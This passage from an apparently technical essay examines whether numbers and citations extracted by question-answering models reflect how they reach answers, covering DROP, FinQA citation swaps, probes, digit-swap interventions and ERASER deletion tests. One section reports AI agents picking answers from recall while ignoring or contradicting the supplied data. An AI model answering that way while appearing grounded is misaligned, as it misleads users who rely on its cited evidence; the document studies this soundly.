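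In the other experiment, one head learned to summarize news articles by choosing three sentences, while the rest of the model learned to answer HotpotQA questions. When given a HotpotQA question and its paragraphs, the summarization head chose sentences that covered 79% of the supporting facts on average. A model trained only on summarization covered 69%, the first three sentences covered 60%, and three random sentences covered 53%. Random sentences scored this high because the texts were short. The researchers had left out the irrelevant paragraphs that normally accompany a HotpotQA question.

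The jointly trained model was slightly worse at summarizing news, so better summarizing in general doesn't explain its lead. Without the question, its score fell from 79% to 66%, a little below that of the summarization-only model. The head must therefore have used the question to choose sentences, although none of its own training examples contained a question. But as on DROP, the comparison model was never trained on questions of this kind.

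### What a match can hide

A perfect score on a question means that the head marked the same numbers as the worker. It doesn't show what the model did with those numbers, or even whether the head marked them in the right place.

A set of arguments leaves out both the operation and the order of the numbers, so subtraction on {26, 48} could give either 22 or −22. Order matters even more for division. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *FinQA* that division was the most frequent operation in their 8,281 questions about company reports, making up 45% of all steps. A model that divides the right two numbers in the wrong order would still get full marks for its spans.

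Comparing numbers by value also hides mistakes about what they refer to. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a FinQA question about how Intel's share returns compared with a technology index in 2010. The calculation is 157/191, or 0.82. The index stands at 191 in both the 2010 and 2011 columns, so a citation of the 2011 figure has the right value but refers to the wrong year, and a check that compares only values will accept it. Football summaries in DROP could easily cause the same problem, for instance when two players each kick a 43-yard field goal.

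Requiring the same position in the text would be too strict, however. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, a table gives 102,400 both as the total number of shares a company bought back and as the number it bought under a public programme. The report explains that all the purchases belonged to that programme, so either cell is good evidence. One has to read the surrounding text to tell this case from Intel's. (Wrong labels of this kind come up again with the sources that current models cite.)

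A calculation may also need the same value twice, such as when adding the yards of two 20-yard touchdowns. Geva and colleagues describe the arguments and spans as lists but write their overlap as an intersection of sets. If they removed duplicates, a head that marked only one of the touchdowns would have perfect recall.

Other errors make the match look worse than it is. For example, a worker may have marked the wrong numbers, and Geva and colleagues don't report how well their annotators agreed. Qian and colleagues had two financial experts independently check a tenth of their selection tasks, and the experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For DROP, Dua and colleagues measured agreement on answers rather than arguments by having other workers answer the development and test questions, and the kappa for numbers was 0.81.

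A clear question can have more than one correct calculation. Chen and colleagues asked two finance professionals to answer 200 FinQA questions and write out their steps. The professionals agreed on 92.65% of the answers but only 86.76% of the calculations. Chen and colleagues warn that comparing a model's steps with a single reference will mark some correct solutions as wrong.

Suppose a question about the census passage asks what percentage of Moldova's residents are rural. The passage says that 38.2% live in cities, so a worker might mark that number and subtract it from 100 to get 61.8. The passage also gives 1,144,428 urban and 1,853,807 rural residents, and dividing the rural figure by the sum of the two also gives 61.8. If a model used those two populations and its extraction head marked them, its spans would be faithful, but their recall and precision against the worker's span would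 both be 0.

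## Does extracting the right numbers go with the right answer?

Extracting the right numbers correlates moderately with getting the right answer. For each of their 400 annotated questions, Geva and colleagues compared the share of the annotated numbers that MSEGenBERT's extraction head marked (its argument recall) with the F1 of the model's answer. The Spearman correlation was 0.351, with a p-value of 5.6 × 10⁻¹³. They conclude that the model performs better when the head covers the arguments.

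### How strong is a correlation of 0.351?

The Spearman correlation here is the ordinary correlation between the questions' ranks by recall and their ranks by F1. Tied questions each get the average of the places they share. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. Many questions tie, because F1 on a number question is nearly always 0 or 100 and recall, with about two arguments per question, is mostly 0, 0.5 or 1.

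If recall and F1 were unrelated, a sample of 400 questions would produce a correlation this large less than once in a trillion tries. That tiny p-value doesn't measure the strength of the correlation, since a correlation of only 0.17 would also have a p-value below 0.001 in a sample of this size. The usual formula puts the true correlation between about 0.26 and 0.43.

Invented counts make the size easier to picture. The 164 questions in the first row below are the 41% of the 400 on which the head actually found every argument. The other counts assume that the model answered 70% of the 400 questions correctly, which is close to its F1 on all of DROP.

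| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every argument marked | 146 | 18 | 164 |
| At least one argument missing | 134 | 102 | 236 |

In this table, the correlation between perfect recall and a right answer is 0.35. The model is right 89% of the time when the head finds every argument and 57% of the time when it doesn't, which would help someone decide whether to check an answer. Yet nearly half of the right answers come with at least one argument missing. Most of these cases are unavoidable, because there are 280 right answers and only 164 questions with perfect recall. Even if all 164 of those answers were right, the correlation would be only 0.55.

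The correlation hardly changes in the three variants in which the extraction head and the decoder have less in common. It is 0.32 and 0.33 with the deeper extraction heads and 0.35 with the separate decoder, although these heads found every argument on only about a quarter of the questions. This can happen because a head that marks one number where it used to mark two loses recall on many questions at once, so the ranking of the questions can stay much the same. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how complete the spans are.

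### Four combinations of answer and evidence

When the model answers the census question correctly and the head marks all three populations, the spans may show how the model computed its answer, or the head may only have learned which numbers a question with the word "combined" refers to.

Now suppose the model correctly answers 72,024 but the head marks only Cahul. The decoder may have used all three populations, in which case the spans are incomplete. Or the model may have reached the total without using the other two, and then the head omitted nothing that the model used. If the model's accuracy on the 400 questions was anywhere near 70%, correct answers with missing spans were common.

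A wrong answer with all the right numbers marked could be a slip in arithmetic, such as a missed carry. It could also mean that the decoder used different numbers from the ones the head marked. Having the evidence and still getting the answer wrong remains common in newer systems. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a system that chooses which paragraphs to read before it answers. Of its 2,758 wrong answers, 1,510 came after it had read every paragraph that the benchmark labels as necessary. (Some of these are only differently worded right answers, since the scoring required an exact match.)

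The remaining combination is a wrong answer with arguments missing, and here a more faithful head can have lower recall. If the model adds Ungheni's population instead of Orhei's and answers 83,787, a faithful head would mark Cahul, Soroca and Ungheni, and its recall would be 2/3. A head that marked the three correct towns would have perfect recall but would not show which numbers the model used. So if a model often uses the wrong numbers, a faithful extractor should have low recall on those questions, and tuning the head for higher recall would make it less faithful.

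If the extraction head is faithful, meaning that it extracts the numbers the model used, its recall should correlate positively with answer F1. When the model uses a wrong number, its answer is nearly always wrong, and a faithful head loses recall on the same question. Arithmetic errors weaken the correlation because recall stays high while F1 falls to 0, and lucky guesses weaken it because F1 is high despite low recall. Nobody knows how often MSEGenBERT made arithmetic errors or lucky guesses, so we can't say what the correlation would have been for a fully faithful head.

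### Hard questions could lower both scores

Extraction and answer accuracy can be positively correlated even if the extracted spans don't show how the model computed its answer. Some questions are harder than others, and the extraction head and the decoder might fail separately on a hard one.

Difficulty alone could produce the whole correlation, but only if it had a very large effect on both scores. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On the easy ones, the model answers 98% correctly and the head finds every argument 69% of the time. On the hard ones, these figures fall to 42% and 13%. Within each half, the head does no better when the answer is right than when it is wrong. When the halves are combined, the correlation is again about 0.35. A smaller effect of difficulty would explain part of the correlation.

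The number of arguments in a calculation is one likely source of the correlation. When there are more arguments, a head that marks only one or two numbers misses more of them, and the decoder has harder arithmetic to do. Recall and answer accuracy would then both fall, whether or not the spans show how the model computed the answer.

Difficulty has a similar effect on written reasoning. *RusFinChain* (2026), a Russian benchmark of step-by-step financial calculations, scores both the steps a model writes and its final result. Between the basic and advanced tasks, the score for steps fell from 0.72 to 0.62 and the share of correct results from 0.37 to 0.21.

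Geva and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.17 on DROP for MSEBERT, the model trained on span questions without a decoder. It's unclear what this number means, because MSEBERT can only copy from the input and the answers to these 400 questions aren't there, so its own F1 should be 0 almost everywhere. If they used MSEGenBERT's F1 instead, then how well one model extracted spans weakly predicted how well another, trained separately, answered the questions. The natural explanation would be that some questions are harder for both models, and question difficulty might account for a good part of the 0.35 as well.

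Two analyses would help to separate the explanations. One is to train MSEGenBERT several times and look only at questions that some of the trained models get right and others get wrong. The question is then equally hard for all of them, so if recall is still higher for the models that answer correctly, the difficulty of the question can't be the reason. (A lapse in the shared encoder could still spoil both outputs at once.)

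The other analysis uses the model's wrong answers, and I expect it would be more informative. For a wrong answer like 83,787, we can search the passage for numbers that add up to it and check whether the head marked those numbers or the annotated ones. If the extracted spans are faithful, the head should have marked the numbers that give the wrong total, which we would have no reason to expect from the question's difficulty alone. This only works when few combinations of numbers produce the answer, so it would be of little use for an answer like 3. Geva and colleagues did neither analysis.

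*Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, a master's thesis (Smink, 2026), has data suited to comparing a model's different attempts at the same question. A seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on DeepSeek's outputs, wrote up to 20 reasoning traces for each FinQA question. An automatic judge checked the traces for scoping errors, where the model attaches a number to the wrong year, unit or group. On FinQA, and on a set of fact-checking claims supplied with good evidence, traces with such an error had 0.58 to 0.89 times the odds of a right answer compared with traces without one.

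Smink's regression accounts for the similarity between traces for the same question, which makes its error bars more accurate. But it still compares traces across questions, so question difficulty can still contribute to the result. Comparing only traces for the same question would remove that effect. The judge is also fairly noisy. It flagged an error in 22% of the right FinQA traces and 27% of the wrong ones, whereas a human who read 41 traces found errors in 1 of the 26 right ones and 10 of the 15 wrong ones. The link between errors and wrong answers is far stronger in the human's labels than in the judge's, but the human's sample is very small.

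In fact-checking claims with evidence from a search system, the human found scoping errors in 8 of 19 traces with right verdicts and 9 of 19 with wrong ones, which shows no link between these errors and the answer. A wrong number often leaves a verdict (true, false or conflicting) unchanged, whereas a wrong number in a sum usually changes the total.

### Right answers without the question or the passage

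The argument that faithful extraction implies a correlation assumes that models usually reach right answers by using the right numbers. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, give reasons to doubt this for the DROP models of the time. They tested six of these models on 5,850 development questions with number answers and 998 that ask for a comparison. The six included GenBERT and TASE, whose extraction head MSEGenBERT uses.

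They first cut each question into chunks of three words, two words or one word and put the chunks in random order. With single words, a question about how long a population took to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100 begins "10000 for from years to decrease it". In a separate test, they kept only the first five, three or two words of the question. They give detailed results for three of the models. The F1 scores below are averages over four groups of questions of equal size:

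| Model | Original | Chunks of 3 | Chunks of 2 | Single words | First 5 words | First 3 words | First 2 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTMSN | 78 | 73 | 67 | 50 | 23 | 12 | 6 |
| NeRd | 79 | 74 | 71 | 61 | 25 | 15 | 9 |
| TASE | 79 | 72 | 63 | 34 | 24 | 12 | 9 |

Most of the six models stayed above 35 even when every word in the question was out of place. Al-Negheimish and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on superficial patterns instead of reasoning about the question. I think the shuffled questions are weaker evidence for this than they suggest, at least about the arguments. The scrambled question still contains "years", "population", "decrease" and both figures, so a person could probably work out what it means. A model that did the same would be ignoring grammar but could still be finding the right two dates in the passage and subtracting them.

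The results on truncated questions are harder to dismiss. NeRd still scored 25 on them, though a fragment like "How many years did it" doesn't mention a population. The models did better when the passage had fewer numbers. With five words of the question, MTMSN scored 30 on passages with at most 12 numbers and 17 on passages with more than 23. This suggests that the models were guessing among the possible calculations. With the whole question, having more numbers in the passage made little difference (79 against 74), so the extra numbers probably didn't make the questions themselves harder.

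A model can also get some answers right by guessing common ones. The five most frequent answers cover almost 20% of the data. When NeRd saw only the first two words, it gave exactly the right answer to 17.75% of the questions whose answers were among the ten most common, and to 4.2% of the rest.

Finally, the researchers kept the question and replaced the passage. They used a random passage from the same set of questions, a dummy passage consisting of "This is a sentence." and one fixed passage from the hidden test set. Here the models cannot have used the arguments, because the arguments were gone. F1 fell to between 10 and 17, and most of the answers that were still right were to comparison questions. The next table shows how many comparison questions each model had answered correctly with the real passage, and what share of those it still got right (one test failed to run):

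| Model | Right with the real passage | Random passage | Dummy passage | Fixed passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 635 | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| MTMSN | 728 | 56% | – | 58% |
| NeRd | 758 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| GenBERT | 704 | 57% | 25% | 37% |
| TASE | 829 | 63% | 60% | 56% |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 22% | 16% | 28% |

A comparison question usually names both candidates, for example by asking whether a town has more households or more people. A model that picked one of the two at random would keep about half of its right answers, so the figures for MTMSN and GenBERT aren't remarkable. NAQANet and NeRd kept well over half, so they must have been answering many of these questions from the wording alone. Common sense is enough to answer the one about households and people.

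The correlation is based on 400 questions whose answers are all numbers missing from the input. A model could sometimes answer one correctly by guessing a common small number, though not by picking a name from the question. Each lucky guess adds a right answer unrelated to the arguments, however faithful the extraction head was.

Current models can also answer correctly without using the evidence, by recalling the answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave AI agents 18 multiple-choice questions about data on individual cells. The agents built on Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data files and 83% with only the question and some background.

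The researchers then made versions of the files in which the evidence for the answer was missing or pointed to a different option. They counted a right answer as grounded only if the same agent also reacted to the missing evidence and switched to the other option when the evidence pointed there. By this measure, the Claude agents' score fell from 95% to 41%. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left".

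The agents could use the data when they had to. On ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li replaced the names of genes with meaningless codes. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Accuracy and grounding didn't go together across models, either. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly and had a grounded score of 31%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 87% of the time and had the highest grounded score, 56%. (With six agents, this could be chance.)

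These rates won't apply to the census question, which has no options to eliminate. But DROP's passages come from Wikipedia, which was almost certainly in current models' training data, so the models may be able to reproduce some of the facts without the passage.

### Right results with the wrong cells cited

Xu and colleagues provide enough detail to fill in the four combinations for a more recent model. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 96 FinQA questions that each need a single operation, and collected two traces per question. In each trace, the model listed two numbers, where in the report it found each one, and the operation. A separate program then did the arithmetic.

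Of the 192 results, 170 matched the answer key, 21 did not and one was unavailable. In 27 of the 170, the model had cited cells in the wrong financial role, for example the wrong year or the wrong line of the accounts. Leaving out two traces whose citations the review could not settle, their counts work out as follows:

| | Result matches the key | Result does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Cited cells support the calculation | 143 | 10 |
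| Cited cells do not support it | 27 | 10 |

The answer was right in 93% of the traces with good citations and 73% of the others, a correlation of about 0.26. This is a little weaker than the correlation on DROP, though there are two traces per question, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of traces.

In this setup, the program calculates with the numbers in the trace, so those numbers certainly produced the result. That removes one of the doubts about MSEGenBERT, but we still can't be sure where the model got the numbers. It can write down the right number and cite the wrong cell, and in all 27 traces the correct evidence was elsewhere in the excerpt.

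GPT-4.1-mini also wrote down its own answer, which matched the key in only 159 traces. The program corrected 13 of the model's answers and turned 2 correct ones wrong. In the 13 corrected traces, the model extracted the right numbers but gave the wrong answer. The error was clearly in its arithmetic, because the program got the right result from the same numbers and operation.

Comparing the model's quotation and number with the text at the cited place caught all 27 traces with bad citations, but it also rejected 33 of the 153 with good ones. To see what happens when the numbers agree, the researchers made same-number swaps, which kept the calculation fixed but moved one citation to another cell with the same value. In the Intel question, for example, they moved the citation for the index from the 2010 column to the 2011 column. They then asked Jev, a model that returns probabilities, whether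 the cited cells supported the calculation.

With a probability cutoff of 0.8, Jev accepted four of the six swaps that moved a citation to a clearly wrong role. It also rejected two of six harmless swaps, where both cells expressed the same fact. When the researchers repeated the column heading next to the citation, Jev rejected all four wrong-role swaps they retested, but its probability for the two harmless swaps they retested fell to 0.785, just under the cutoff.

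The labels on the 192 original traces are uncertain because the assistant that assigned them, apparently an AI system, was not blinded to the results, and people have not finished confirming its labels. In a follow-up with 36 new questions, one person who was not an author labelled the swaps without seeing Jev's outputs and disagreed with the assistant on eight. If the assistant was as unreliable on the original traces, the count of 27 could be off by several in either direction.

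Models also give right answers with poor evidence on other financial benchmarks, at very different rates. In 43.56% of the calculation samples in *FinReasoning* (2026), the answer was correct but the cited data source or field differed from the reference. In *FinFIRST* (2026), which tests AI systems that search for financial information, 201 of 1,150 correct answers (17%) lacked some of the required evidence. The benchmarks define failure differently. *FinReasoning* may count an equally good source as a mismatch, so its higher figure probably includes some valid evidence.

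### Comparing averages

Several recent papers compare a system's average accuracy with the average quality of its evidence. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) ran a small Qwen model on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. It answered 53.53% of them correctly, and its citations had an average fidelity of 71.55%, where fidelity is the harmonic mean of precision and recall computed on the titles of the cited documents. *ViTaB-A* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for questions about tables. Models answered about 50% to 60% correctly, but they identified the supporting rows and columns with only about 33% accuracy for images of tables and close to random accuracy for tables in JSON, a text format for data.

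The 18-point gap between two averages can't show that answers and citations are decoupled, though Faizan and Alharthi treat it as evidence that they are. The overall fidelity would still be 71.55% if all the right answers had perfect citations and the wrong answers averaged 39%, and answers and citations would then be closely linked. Testing for a link requires both scores for each question, which Geva and colleagues had. *CiteVQA* (2026) examines this relation for questions about documents and finds that accuracy tends to rise with the quality of the cited evidence, except among the answers with the worst evidence.

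The fidelity score only measures whether the model named the right documents, so a model could cite the correct article but use the wrong sentence. The answers also had to match the reference wording closely, so 53.53% is probably an underestimate.

Faizan and Alharthi also give an example in which the model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It said yes and cited the two right documents. The researchers removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn and measured how much the output changed. They report that seven uncited documents influenced the output and that one of the two cited documents had only weak influence.

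But the average change was 0.97, so even the least influential of the ten documents must have scored at least 0.65. "Weak" here only means below the median for this question. Removing almost any document changed most of the output, so the example mainly shows that the model's wording was unstable.

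## Do the extracted numbers cause the answer?

A model's internal values can contain information that the model never uses. MSEGenBERT's extraction head could therefore be marking numbers that the decoder doesn't use, and recall, precision and correlation can't rule this out because they only compare outputs. Testing whether the marked numbers affect the answer requires changing them and seeing what the decoder then writes.

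### Probes and extraction heads

Researchers usually look for information inside a model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal values. Training the probe doesn't change the model. To look for carries, for example, they record the model's vectors for many sums and train a probe to predict from each vector whether the sum had a carry. If the probe succeeds on new sums, the vectors contain information about carries.

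Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns that a powerful probe may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the model. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, it can memorize, and its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. A probe that passes this check still shows only that the information is present in the model. In one experiment that Belinkov describes, researchers trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' vectors. One possible reason, mentioned in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that a vector can hold information left over from earlier processing that has no effect on later steps.

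*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes on three-digit problems recover the digits the model is about to write and the digits of the correct answer about equally well. A model may therefore represent the right answer and still write a wrong one, although the two sets of digits are the same whenever the model is right.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared the quantities they could decode from models with the quantities that mattered for two-digit addition and multiplication. They looked for 108 quantities, such as operands, carries and partial products, at five layers of three fairly small and old models (GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B). They could decode 89% of the 1,620 combinations of quantity, layer and model, but much of this information overlapped. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last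 digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for either quantity can succeed by detecting the other.

They then erased the part of the model's internal values where a quantity formed a regular pattern, and compared the effect with that of erasing random parts of the same size. For the main quantities in the written method, the erasure clearly affected the model's score for the right answer in 154 of 337 cases (46%). These 337 cases had already passed a test for a regular pattern, so the share among all decodable cases could be lower.

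Failing to find an effect isn't conclusive either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to change a model's answers by pushing its internal values in the direction that a probe had found for carries. The researchers compared this with equally large pushes in random directions and found that the carry direction did not control the answer. But they pushed at one token and one layer at a time, so they would have missed a carry mechanism spread over several. A probe can also find the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines how Llama-2-7B represents people's birth years, for which earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's output. It concludes that some probes favour features that predict the birth year but don't steer the model.

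Geva and colleagues point out two differences between an extraction head and a probe. The head is trained together with the decoder, so it helps shape the encoder's vectors, whereas a probe reads the vectors of a finished model. The head also isn't trained to find arguments. A probe trained on the crowdworkers' annotations might learn from them which numbers a question needs, so the extraction head's marks are more interesting than a probe's.

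### Swapping two digits

To test whether the decoder uses the marked numbers, Geva and colleagues intervened in its cross-attention, the attention it pays to the encoder's vectors. These vectors serve both as keys, which help to set the attention weights, and as values, which supply the content. The researchers left the keys alone and exchanged two of the values:

attention(Q, H, H) becomes attention(Q, H, Hᵢ↔ⱼ)

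Here H is the list of encoder vectors, Q holds the decoder's own vectors, which it compares with the keys, and i and j are the two positions. The procedure for each question was:

1. Let the model answer normally and record the number it writes.
2. Among all the digits in the input, find the one that the extraction head rates most likely to begin a span.
3. Choose a second digit at random.
4. Swap the value vectors of the two digits and let the decoder write its answer again.

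As a baseline, they swapped the two digits that the head rated most likely to be outside any span.

In the census question, suppose the head gives its highest rating to the 2 at the start of Cahul's 28,763, and the randomly chosen digit is the 6 at the start of Chisinau's 644,204. If the decoder adds the three populations and gets each digit from that digit's value vector, it will treat Cahul's population as 68,763. The total should rise by 40,000, from 72,024 to 112,024, because the ten-thousands digit of Cahul's population rises by 4. Chisinau's population would also change, to 244,204, but this shouldn't affect the answer.

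The researchers ran the test on 6,051 development questions for which MSEGenBERT wrote a number. The main swap changed 2,460 of the answers (40.6%). The baseline swap changed two (0.03%), both of which the main swap also changed.

They also checked whether the size of the change was predictable. If d and d′ are the swapped digits, and n and n′ are the answers before and after, they called a change predictable when

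|n − n′| = |d − d′| × 10ᶜ for some whole number c.

Swapping a 7 with a 9 should change the answer by 2, 20, 0.2 and so on. This held for 543 of the 2,460 changed answers (22.1%), compared with the 10% that Geva and colleagues give for random guessing. Before the swap, the model had answered 76% of these 543 cases exactly right, compared with 69% of the others. They conclude that the extracted spans affect the decoder's output, that spans marked as irrelevant do not, and that after a swap the model performs the same computation with a different input.

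### What the swap shows

The gap between 2,460 changed answers and two is too large to be luck, so the extraction head's ratings contain information about which digits the decoder depends on. However, the baseline makes the gap look as large as possible because it swaps the two lowest-rated digits. The decoder may give those positions almost no weight, in which case swapping the digits could hardly change the answer. The baseline therefore doesn't tell us about the many digits with ratings in between, such as those in Ungheni's population.

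The swaps also differ in two other ways. The main swap includes a random digit, which could belong to a number that the decoder uses, while the baseline includes no random digit. The top-rated digit is usually the first digit of its number, because first digits are the most likely to begin a span. Changing a first digit changes a sum the most, whereas a baseline digit can come from anywhere in a number.

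The researchers also didn't require the top-rated digit to be part of a span that the head marked. Some digit always has the highest rating, even if the head marks nothing, so the experiment tests the head's ranking of digits more directly than its extracted spans. It also tests only one digit per question. If changing the first digit of Cahul's population changes the total, we still don't know whether the decoder used Soroca's and Orhei's, and a claim about "the extracted numbers" requires testing all three.

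Most answers didn't change at all. Some of these cases are harmless, since a question that asks the model to count field goals may not depend on any digit, and the two swapped digits can be equal. To see how many changes to expect, consider a perfect adder that gets every digit from its value vector. The census passage has 77 digits besides the 2 at the start of Cahul's population, and swapping that 2 with each of them gives these results:

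| Second digit | Number of swaps | Change in the total | Counts as predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another 2 | 11 | None | – |
| A different digit in one of the three populations | 11 | For example, 9,900 | No |
| A different digit anywhere else | 55 | Digit difference × 10,000 | Yes |

The middle row arises because such a swap changes the sum in two places. For example, if the 2 in Cahul's number changes places with the 1 in Soroca's 22,196, Cahul's number falls by 10,000 and Soroca's rises by 100. The total falls by 9,900, which breaks the rule even though the adder worked correctly.

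So a perfect adder would change its answer in 86% of the swaps, and 83% of those changes would be predictable. MSEGenBERT's figures over all its number questions were 41% and 22%. The comparison is rough because other questions respond differently from this one, but questions that ask for a count and unlucky swaps are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Only 543 of the 6,051 questions (9%) produced a predictable change, which is weak support for the conclusion that the model performs the same computation with a different argument.

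The figures may be low because the swap doesn't cleanly replace one digit with another. The encoder's vector for the 2 in 28,763 also contains information about its context, and the neighbouring vectors may still contain information about the 2. A decoder that uses those neighbouring vectors could keep its answer, and one that receives Chisinau's context along with the 6 could make errors that no simple rule predicts. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the decoder didn't use the number.

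The chance level of 10% is also questionable, since Geva and colleagues don't derive it. Two different digits chosen at random differ by 1 in 20% of cases, by 2 in 18%, and so on down to 2% for a difference of 9. If a swap merely disturbed the decoder, so that one digit of the answer changed to another at random, the change would match the rule about 14% of the time. If the disturbance always moved a digit up or down by one, it would match 20% of the time. Changes to several digits of a long answer, however, would rarely match by chance. Pairing each observed change with the swapped digits from a different question and counting the matches would give a better estimate.

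The rule is also looser than it needs to be, because it accepts any power of ten and either direction. In the example with Cahul and Chisinau, it would accept a fall of 4 as well as the correct rise of 40,000. Requiring the correct power of ten and direction would exclude many chance matches.

The gap in accuracy (76% against 69%) is too large to be chance with this many questions. We would expect such a gap if the model answers correctly by calculating with the top-rated number. It could also arise because the two groups contain different kinds of question. Changing a digit has a simple effect on a sum or a difference, but not on a percentage or a count, and the model may be better at some of these than at others.

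### A stronger control

A fairer baseline would use numbers that are prominent in the passage but aren't arguments. Ungheni's 32,828 is a good candidate because it is also a town's population, is similar in size, and appears in the same sentence as the three arguments. One could replace the first digit of Ungheni's population and, separately, the first digit of Cahul's with the same random digit, and measure how often each change alters the answer. If both alter it equally often, the decoder may be sensitive to any prominent number.

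The 400 annotated questions could be used to test whether the head's marks are faithful or only plausible. The most useful numbers for this test are those on which the head and the crowdworkers disagree. If the head reflects what the decoder uses, changing a number that only the head marked should affect the answer more often than changing one that only the crowdworkers listed. If the opposite happens, the crowdworkers' list is the better guide to what the decoder uses. Geva and colleagues don't report results for either kind of change.

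Any intervention on a model's internal values can also create combinations of values that never occur in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across a wide range of methods. These combinations are sometimes harmless, but they can also activate pathways that are normally dormant, making the model appear to use a mechanism that it doesn't. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers still dispute how often one kind of intervention misleads in this way.

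The digit swap is open to the same doubt, because the decoder never received Chisinau's content at Cahul's position during training. The baseline only partly resolves this doubt, because if the decoder gives almost no weight to the baseline digits, it barely receives the unnatural combination. Swapping Ungheni's digits would be a better check here too.

Editing the number in the passage itself avoids some of these problems, because the encoder then produces a consistent set of vectors. (Repeating such substitutions can help to recover the whole formula, which is a separate question.)

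### Deleting the marked text

The most common test of this kind deletes text instead of changing it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, proposed two measures that researchers still use widely. Let x be the input, r the marked text, and m the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

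sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model loses confidence when the marked text is removed, so the text matters. A negative score means the model becomes more confident without it. A low sufficiency score is better, because it means the marked text alone is nearly enough for the model to give the same answer.

For the census question, m(x) is the probability of 72,024. Suppose this is 0.57, and suppose the model really does add the three populations. The other probabilities below are also invented, and the question itself stays in the input throughout:

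| Marked text | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahul, Soroca and Orhei's populations | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Cahul's population only | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Ungheni, Cahul and Soroca's populations | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| The whole passage | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

Comprehensiveness is the same in every row because a sum needs all of its arguments, so deleting one ruins the answer as much as deleting all three. Despite its name, the measure can't show here whether the marked evidence is complete. Sufficiency is worse when a town is missing or wrong, but marking everything gets a perfect score. DeYoung and colleagues limit this problem for methods that score every word by keeping only as many top-scoring words as people marked on average.

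Even the three correct populations don't get a perfect sufficiency score in the table, because the input no longer includes the town names. Without them, nothing directly shows that the numbers belong to the three towns in the question.

DeYoung and colleagues' results show why these measures are useful alongside human annotations. On film reviews, they compared attention weights with LIME, a method that changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Attention agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1), while LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, with 0.058 for random scores). The comprehensiveness comparison somewhat favours LIME, because LIME looks for words whose removal changes the output, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

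### Unnatural inputs

Deleting the populations from the census passage leaves a fragment such as "Cahul with , Soroca with and Orhei with". The model has probably never seen text like this, so a lower probability for 72,024 could come from the missing numbers or from the strange wording. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, credit the most concrete form of this objection to Hooker and colleagues, but don't find it strong enough. They argue that, for one particular trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the prediction to change.

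They object for a different reason. People expect an explanation to show what a model has learned to treat as evidence, but on inputs unlike any in its training data, the model's behaviour depends heavily on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

Their example is a model that learns to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces the word with a mask symbol and sees how the prediction changes. The symbol is the same for every word and never appeared in training on this task. Every importance score therefore depends on the model's prediction for that symbol, which reflects nothing the model learned from the data.

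Hase and colleagues address this by training models on such inputs. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The models lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average across six datasets and became much more robust to deletions.

This remedy suits text classification better than arithmetic. A film review with half its words missing often still contains some evidence that it is favourable, but a census passage without Orhei's population provides no basis for the answer 72,024. Training a model to give that answer anyway would teach it to guess or memorize. Replacing a number with another of similar size seems better than deleting it, because the text stays natural.

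Researchers have since refined the deletion tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes versions that alter a word's internal representation instead of deleting it, and versions that adjust the scores so researchers can compare different models.

### Highlights with a known source

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, built questions for which they could tell where the model's answer came from. They first asked a model a question without any context, such as where the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters. They then gave it a passage that contradicted its answer, such as one placing the club in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have got that from the passage, so a good highlight should point there.

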